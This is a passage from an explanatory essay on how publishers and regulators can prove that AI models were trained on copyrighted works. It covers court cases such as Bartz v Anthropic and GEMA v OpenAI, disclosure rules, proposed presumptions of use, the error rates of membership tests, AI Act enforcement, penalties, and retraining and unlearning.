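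A confidential audit is much harder to rely on if the developer trained the model without publishing a hash. The developer can still open its archive, but if the article isn't there, the inspector may be unable to tell whether the developer never had it or deleted it later. *DCS* (2026), a study of copyright detection, reports that some developers never kept a full record of their data sources, so their archives may be incomplete even if they deleted nothing.

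## Court cases, the burden of proof and penalties

An auditor can do little about records that a developer never kept, but a court can sometimes count their absence against the developer. In the leading cases so far, the evidence of what a model was trained on came from company documents, admissions and long passages in a chatbot's answers. None of the four cases below depended on a membership inference test. A publisher without evidence that its work was used can demand the developer's records in a US lawsuit, but a court in continental Europe will usually first want some evidence of use. Some lawmakers therefore want to make developers prove that they didn't use a work.

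| Case | Evidence of use in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v Anthropic (US) | Emails, file names, catalogues and admissions | Training was fair use but keeping pirated books was not; $1.5 billion settlement |
| GEMA v OpenAI (Germany) | Song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers | Infringement; OpenAI appealed |
| Getty Images v Stability AI (UK) | Stability's admission that it used some Getty images | Getty dropped the training claim for lack of evidence that training took place in the UK |
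| Like Company v Google (EU) | None | Adviser to the court recommends leaving the training questions unanswered |

### Bartz v Anthropic: file names and catalogues

The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), written by Judge William Alsup, traces their books through the company. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million books from the pirate library LibGen that June. In July 2022, Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror.

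Most file names in Books3 identified the book, and Anthropic had downloaded catalogues for the other two collections with titles, authors and ISBNs. An expert could therefore check all three collections for the authors' books without testing Claude, and could count five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*.

It was harder to establish which copies went into which model. Anthropic's engineers selected different parts of the library for different models, and the company said it couldn't count all the copies it had made. It had given the authors a spreadsheet of what was in several training datasets, but took it back in April 2025. Alsup held these gaps against Anthropic because it had to prove fair use and was asking him to rule on that defence before a trial. He still had enough evidence to find that at least one work by each author had gone through every stage, including training.

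In June 2025, Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought were fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He then let the three authors represent the owners of nearly half a million books. With damages of up to $150,000 per book, Anthropic faced a theoretical liability of more than $70 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

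Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, rights holders had claimed about 91% of the books.

The pirated copies Anthropic paid for in the settlement may not be the ones it trained on, although Fortune (2026) describes the settlement as payment for training Claude on pirated books. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that none of its commercially released models had trained on any part of LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained models on parts of both, but the finding and the statement can both be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially. If the statement is true, even a perfect test of the public Claude models could have missed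 the copying that led to the $1.5 billion settlement.

### GEMA v OpenAI: lyrics in the answers

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them in response to simple requests, and Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that GEMA didn't need deceptive prompts. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court compared the answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The 50-token extraction test relies on the same reasoning, although the court didn't calculate an error rate.

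The court found two kinds of infringing copy, one in the model's weights and one in the chatbot's answers. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court accepted that the text and data mining exception covers copying to build a training dataset, but not memorisation in the model. Because an opt-out cancels only the exception, GEMA could win on memorisation without proving that a valid opt-out was in place when OpenAI collected the lyrics.

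The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

Most publishers would have trouble repeating GEMA's success, because popular lyrics appear on many websites and models memorise repeated text much more readily. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was barely extractable from any model, is more typical. In Kadrey's lawsuit against Meta, the company's records still established that it had copied his books. He lost because the judge found too little evidence that Meta's use had harmed the market for them.

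### Getty v Stability AI: training in another country

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability admitted that it had trained the model on at least some images from Getty's websites, and early versions sometimes produced pictures with a distorted Getty watermark. Few rights holders have such good evidence that their work was used.

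The evidence wasn't enough to support Getty's direct copyright claims, because UK copyright law covers copying in the UK and Getty had no proof that the training took place there. Lexis+ reports that Getty abandoned those claims in June 2025, during closing submissions.

Getty kept its claim that Stability had imported an infringing copy into the UK in the form of the model itself. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim in November 2025, holding that the model's weights weren't an infringing copy because they had never contained or stored Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about the watermarks, and the judge later gave it permission to appeal on the importation point.

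The evidence in this case differed from that in GEMA's, which helps explain the apparent conflict between the two decisions. The Munich court had seen a model reproduce particular lyrics almost word for word, while Getty didn't argue that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. A publisher that can extract its own articles from a model is therefore closer to GEMA's position than to Getty's, even if the developer trained the model abroad.

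Proving where a model was trained can be harder than proving that a particular work was used to train it. Server logs may show where a crawler's requests came from, but not where the developer later trained the model. The training-content summaries that the EU requires describe the data, not where the training took place. The newspaper in our example would probably need the developer's internal records or its contracts with a cloud company.

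### Like Company v Google: a summary of an article about dolphins

Like Company runs Hungarian news sites and claims that Google used their articles both to train the models behind its chatbot Gemini and to answer users' questions. Its main example is a July 2023 article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a user named the website, the singer and the dolphin plan, then asked Gemini for a summary. Gemini described a 25-by-15-metre pool and critics who worried about the environment, neither of which was in the article.

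The answer is poor evidence of training. The correct parts could have come from the user's question or from a live web search, and the rest was invented. A publisher that wants to show that a model was trained on an article should turn off web search, ask about the article without giving its main facts, and check the answer for a long passage of the original wording.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He therefore advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. But he was willing to presume that Gemini had used the articles to answer users. Hong reports for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that a language model can't completely rule out memorising text. That general risk doesn't show that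 a model memorised a particular publisher's work, and the lawyer said there was no evidence that Google's model had reproduced these articles.

This part of the claim might have failed even with proof of training, because Like Company relied on the EU's special right for press publishers and not on copyright in the articles. That right covers online uses of press publications, and Szpunar thinks training isn't an online use. A newspaper that owns the copyright in its articles should therefore rely on that copyright too.

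In case the judges want to address training anyway, Szpunar added that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), also sets out his test for chatbot answers. An answer may infringe if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or similar barrier to get the article, or if the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Repeating only the facts is allowed. Rijo notes that the dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe under this test.

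Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had not ruled by early December. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, by a group of copyright scholars, had called the case "factually murky" and urged caution. If the court follows Szpunar, European publishers will have to wait for a case with better evidence before they get a binding answer on training.

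### Disclosure in the US and Europe

A US claimant can see a developer's records before proving that the developer used their data. Once a lawsuit has survived any early motion to dismiss, each side can demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to the dispute. This process, called discovery, also lets lawyers question employees under oath. A judge can punish a company that refuses to comply. If the company deliberately destroyed electronic evidence, the judge can let a jury assume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company.

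Discovery can quickly settle whether a developer used a work. In a class action in California, Google (2025) told the court that it had given the plaintiffs the training data they had asked for. A conversion error had affected about 3% of the data, but Google said it had found and corrected the error within days. The plaintiffs argued that they needed to analyse the data to find out whether Google had used their works, but Google replied that this question was "not genuinely contested". Outside court, a publisher can't learn as much from a training-content summary.

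It can also be slow and expensive. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times had to search the company's training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. The newspaper's lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours on this by November 2024, when OpenAI engineers accidentally erased some of their search results. The two sides may also disagree about which data is relevant. The plaintiffs in the Google case wanted datasets from later stages of training, but Google refused to provide them because it considered the case to be only about pre-training.

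Individual authors can rarely afford to sue. A class action spreads the cost and pays its lawyers from the proceeds. In Bartz, the court awarded the lawyers about $101.56 million, or 6.8% of the settlement.

Courts in continental Europe have narrower powers. Under Article 6 of the EU's Enforcement Directive, which governs intellectual property claims, a court can order a developer to produce evidence if the claimant has presented "reasonably available evidence" that supports its case. The claimant must also specify the evidence it wants, and the court must protect confidential information. Under Article 8, a court can order disclosure of information about the origin and distribution of infringing goods or services, but only in response to a justified request in infringement proceedings.

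A newspaper may therefore be unable to prove use, because it needs the developer's records to do so and can't get them without some evidence of use. GEMA avoided this problem because the lyrics appeared in ChatGPT's answers. The Munich court also largely upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages, according to Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*.

The difference in disclosure between the US and Europe isn't absolute. English courts order much broader disclosure than most courts on the continent. German courts can require a defendant to explain facts that only it knows, once the claimant has made a specific enough allegation. A log that shows GPTBot downloading an opted-out article, or a planted mark that ranks first among 1,000 candidates, might make the allegation specific enough. In the EU, such evidence may be more useful for obtaining the developer's records than for winning without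 them.

### Three proposals to shift the burden

A presumption of use would require a court to accept that a developer used a work unless the developer proves otherwise. Proposals differ mainly in what the rights holder must show before the presumption applies.

In a resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament asked for a rebuttable presumption (one the developer can disprove) against developers that don't meet their transparency duties. The resolution isn't binding, and only the Commission can propose the necessary EU law.

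A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would presume that a work was used to train an AI system whenever a clue from the system's development, deployment or output makes this plausible. A chatbot's detailed imitation of a novelist's characters might be enough, even if the chatbot never repeats a sentence from the novels.

Under the TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained a model on the owner's work could ask a court clerk for a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit. The subpoena would require the developer to hand over copies of the owner's works from its training data, or records that identify them. If the developer refused, courts would presume that it had copied the works.

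| Proposal | What triggers the presumption | How a developer could avoid or disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's resolution | Breach of transparency duties | Make the required disclosures, or prove that it didn't use the work |
| French bill | A clue that makes use plausible | Prove that it didn't use the work |
| TRAIN Act | Failure to answer a subpoena | Answer it, or prove that it didn't copy the work |

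In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, the European Commission promises to investigate ways to strengthen rights holders' position in disputes about training and to explore whether they need further mechanisms for obtaining information. The reply doesn't mention a presumption and commits the Commission only to examining the options. The Commission's autumn consultation on copyright gave supporters of a presumption another opportunity to make their case.

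### For and against a presumption

The main argument for a presumption is that the developer can find out much more easily whether a work was in its training data. With an index of that data, it could look up an article in seconds, while the newspaper that published it might spend years on statistical tests that still miss most of the articles used. Present rules can also reward poor record-keeping, because a developer that deletes its dataset after training makes a claim harder to prove, at least if it does so before anyone threatens to sue. Under a presumption, deleting the dataset would deprive the developer of its best means of defence.

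Developers can object that it's difficult to prove a negative. A search may show that the newspaper's page isn't in the dataset, but not that the dataset contains no paraphrases of it. The problem is worse for a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model and has never seen the original training data. Large companies could more easily afford the searches and legal advice, so a broad presumption could strengthen their position in the market.

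The presumption could also be too easy to trigger. Most large language models draw on Common Crawl. If a site's presence in that archive counts as a clue under the French bill, almost any website owner could invoke the presumption against almost any developer. The presumption might often be correct, but developers also filter out much of what they collect.

A presumption of use would not settle the rest of the case. In the EU, the developer could still argue that there was no valid opt-out, and in the US it could rely on fair use. In Bartz, the authors needed to know where Anthropic's copies of their books came from. A presumption that Anthropic had trained on the books would have helped them little, because Alsup considered the training lawful.

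The TRAIN Act's approach deals best with the objection about proving a negative, because a developer that searches its records honestly doesn't face the presumption. But the owner has to trust the developer's answer. A confidential audit could solve this problem if the law accepted a clean result as a sufficient rebuttal, even if the search couldn't exclude every paraphrase. The law could also let small companies refer the request to whoever trained the original model.

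### What error rate should trigger a presumption?

None of the three proposals specifies an error rate. If rights holders could trigger a presumption with a membership test, a court would have to decide how reliable the test must be. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v Merrell Dow, US federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence can already consider its known or potential error rate. Rights holders would have trouble getting many membership tests on commercial models admitted because nobody outside the company can measure that rate.

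A false-positive rate alone doesn't show how likely it is that the developer used the work. That also depends on how many real uses the test detects and on how likely use was before the test:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

The first test in the table uses the KTH experiment's detection rate for single documents, measured with a near-ideal reference model. The other two are collection-level tests designed to detect 80% of real uses.

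| Test that gives a positive result | Use 1% likely beforehand | Use 10% likely beforehand | Use 50% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single article: detects 3.8%, wrongly flags 1% | 4% | 30% | 79% |
| Collection: detects 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 14% | 64% | 94% |
| Collection: detects 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

In US civil cases, the claimant must generally show that their version is more likely than not to be true. If the probability that the material was used was 10% before testing, a flag on a single article doesn't meet that standard. A positive result from a collection-level test with a 5% false-positive rate does, but about a third of such findings would be wrong. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, which is a stricter standard.

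The acceptable error rate should depend on how much harm a mistake does. If a positive test only obliges the developer to let an inspector search its data, a false positive leads to an unnecessary search and some risk to trade secrets. A 5% rate may be tolerable when a single publisher with other evidence makes the request, but it would be too high if anyone could apply. If the owners of ten thousand websites that a developer had never used all applied, a 5% rate would lead to about 500 unnecessary searches, compared with ten at a rate of 0.1%.

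A presumption of use deserves a stricter limit on the false-positive rate, perhaps 1%, because a developer without complete records may be unable to disprove it. Liability is more serious and calls for an even stricter limit. Suppose 400 newspapers whose archives a developer never used each test its model at a 5% false-positive rate, and a positive result entitles a newspaper to $3,000 for each of 1,000 articles. On average, the developer would wrongly owe 20 newspapers a total of $60 million. At a 0.1% rate, the expected total would be $1.2 million. A court should therefore require a rate of 0.1% or lower before it bases liability mainly on a test, and should still let the developer answer with its records.

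These limits are of little use without rules for running the test. The parties or the court should fix the method, the collection and the threshold before anyone sees the result, so that a claimant can't keep trying tests until one is positive. They must also agree on well-matched comparison documents. A test for a planted mark doesn't need them, so it is the most suitable test for a legal presumption.

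### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office can get information in a way that a publisher can't. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the duties to publish a training-content summary and to have a copyright policy. It can demand documents and other information from a provider. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model through an interface or with access to the source code. The Commission can then require changes or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

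Fines go up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. For one with €100 million, it is €15 million, because 3% would be only €3 million. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing an information request. The provider therefore can't gain much by staying silent, though it might in a European copyright case.

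The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says earlier supervision was very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, received additional questions. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. An employee who knows that a company ignores opt-outs could help the Office more than any test of the finished model.

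When it evaluates a model, the AI Office could also ask the provider for the token probabilities that commercial services withhold, and use them to look for a planted mark. This would give it some evidence of whether the provider's opt-out policy works in practice. But according to the Act's preamble, the Office should check whether providers meet their duties without assessing the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

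### Breach of the AI Act and copyright infringement

A fine under the AI Act wouldn't compensate our newspaper or establish that the developer infringed its copyright. The newspaper would have to bring its own claim in a national court. It might not see the provider's answers to the AI Office, because the Act protects confidential information and trade secrets.

A developer can break either the AI Act or copyright law without breaking the other. One that trains only on text it wrote or licensed, but never publishes a summary, breaches the AI Act without infringing anyone's copyright. Another developer might publish a complete summary and follow a reasonable opt-out policy, yet miss a valid opt-out on our newspaper's site because of a software error. It could be liable for infringement even if the AI Office found its policy adequate.

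Location also matters less under the AI Act. A provider that sells a model in the EU needs a copyright policy that respects EU opt-outs, and according to the Act's preamble, this requirement should apply wherever the training takes place. The AI Office could therefore act against a provider that trained in the US, while a copyright claim over the same training might fail for the same reason as Getty's. This is probably the AI Act's most important contribution to enforcing opt-outs, but the AI Office, not the publisher, decides whether to act.

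### Which penalties deter

A developer that considers only money will ignore a consent rule if the licence costs more than the penalty it expects:

expected penalty = chance of being caught and losing × amount owed

If a licence costs $100 per work and the penalty is $3,000, obeying the rule is cheaper once the chance of being penalised exceeds about 3.3%. If the penalty is only the unpaid licence fee, breaking the rule is cheaper unless the penalty is certain, leaving aside legal costs and damage to the company's reputation.

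This is a weakness in Europe, where courts often base damages on the fee the developer should have paid. The Enforcement Directive treats that fee as a minimum for lump-sum awards, so national courts can go higher. US law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. But the owner usually must have registered the work before the infringement or soon after publication. A newspaper that hasn't done so must prove its actual loss or the developer's profits from its articles. Even for registered articles, a court may count a whole issue as one work.

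The Anthropic settlement gives developers a strong reason not to download pirated books. It gives them less reason to buy licences for training, because Judge Alsup allowed Anthropic to train on books it had bought, often second-hand, and scanned. His ruling doesn't bind other judges, but while it stands, a developer may find a used paperback much cheaper than a licence.

A licence after the fact can be the best result for both sides if the publisher mainly wants to be paid, because the developer keeps its model and the publisher gets income. It is less suitable for an author who never wanted their work used, since it offers only payment. The Anthropic settlement doesn't require authors to accept payment for future use. It releases only claims about acquiring and copying the listed books up to 25 August 2025, so authors can still sue over later conduct or over Claude's output.

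Deleting the data prevents the developer from using the same copies again. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and all copies made from them, except where it has a legal duty to preserve evidence. Deletion doesn't change models already trained on the files. It can also destroy evidence, so before the developer deletes anything, a court should have an inspector record which works were in the data and which models were trained on them.

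Withdrawing a model would hurt a developer far more. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained personal data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. US copyright law also lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies. Whether this could apply to a language model depends partly on whether its weights count as a copy, and the courts in Munich and London reached different results on that question for different models. A court would also have to consider that customers rely on the model and that one publisher's articles are usually a small share of the training data. If developers expect judges to find withdrawal excessive, the threat won't deter them much.

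### Retraining and unlearning

Retraining without the disputed articles is the most reliable way to remove their effect, but it means repeating an entire training run, which is hard to justify for 1,000 articles in a dataset of 10 trillion tokens. The developer would also have to remove syndicated copies and long quotations, because a retrained model can still complete many passages if only their exact copies are removed.

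Developers use machine unlearning to try to achieve the same result by adjusting the finished model. For example, they can continue training the model to make the article's wording less likely, while also training it on other text to preserve unrelated abilities. This takes far less computation than retraining, but each article's influence is spread across weights that the model also uses for other text. The adjustment may therefore leave the article recoverable if it is too weak, or damage what the model learned from other sources if it is too strong.

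It's also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. A model may stop reciting a passage but still contain it, and further training could bring the passage back, much as fine-tuning on other novels led commercial models to recite books. A membership test can't show that unlearning worked either, because it would probably have missed most of the articles even before unlearning.

Unlearning is therefore a weak substitute for consent, though it may help stop a model from reciting a specific text. If GEMA's lyrics appear in an answer, for instance, a filter can block them immediately, but the copy in the weights would remain.

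A more practical order would apply to the developer's next model. Developers replace their leading models often and prepare a dataset for each new one anyway. A court could require the developer to pay for past use, remove the articles and their near-duplicates from the new dataset, and let an inspector search it before training begins. Removing the articles at that stage takes little extra work, and the inspector can check the result directly instead of inferring it from the model. The old model would stay in use for a time, so the payment should cover that period too.
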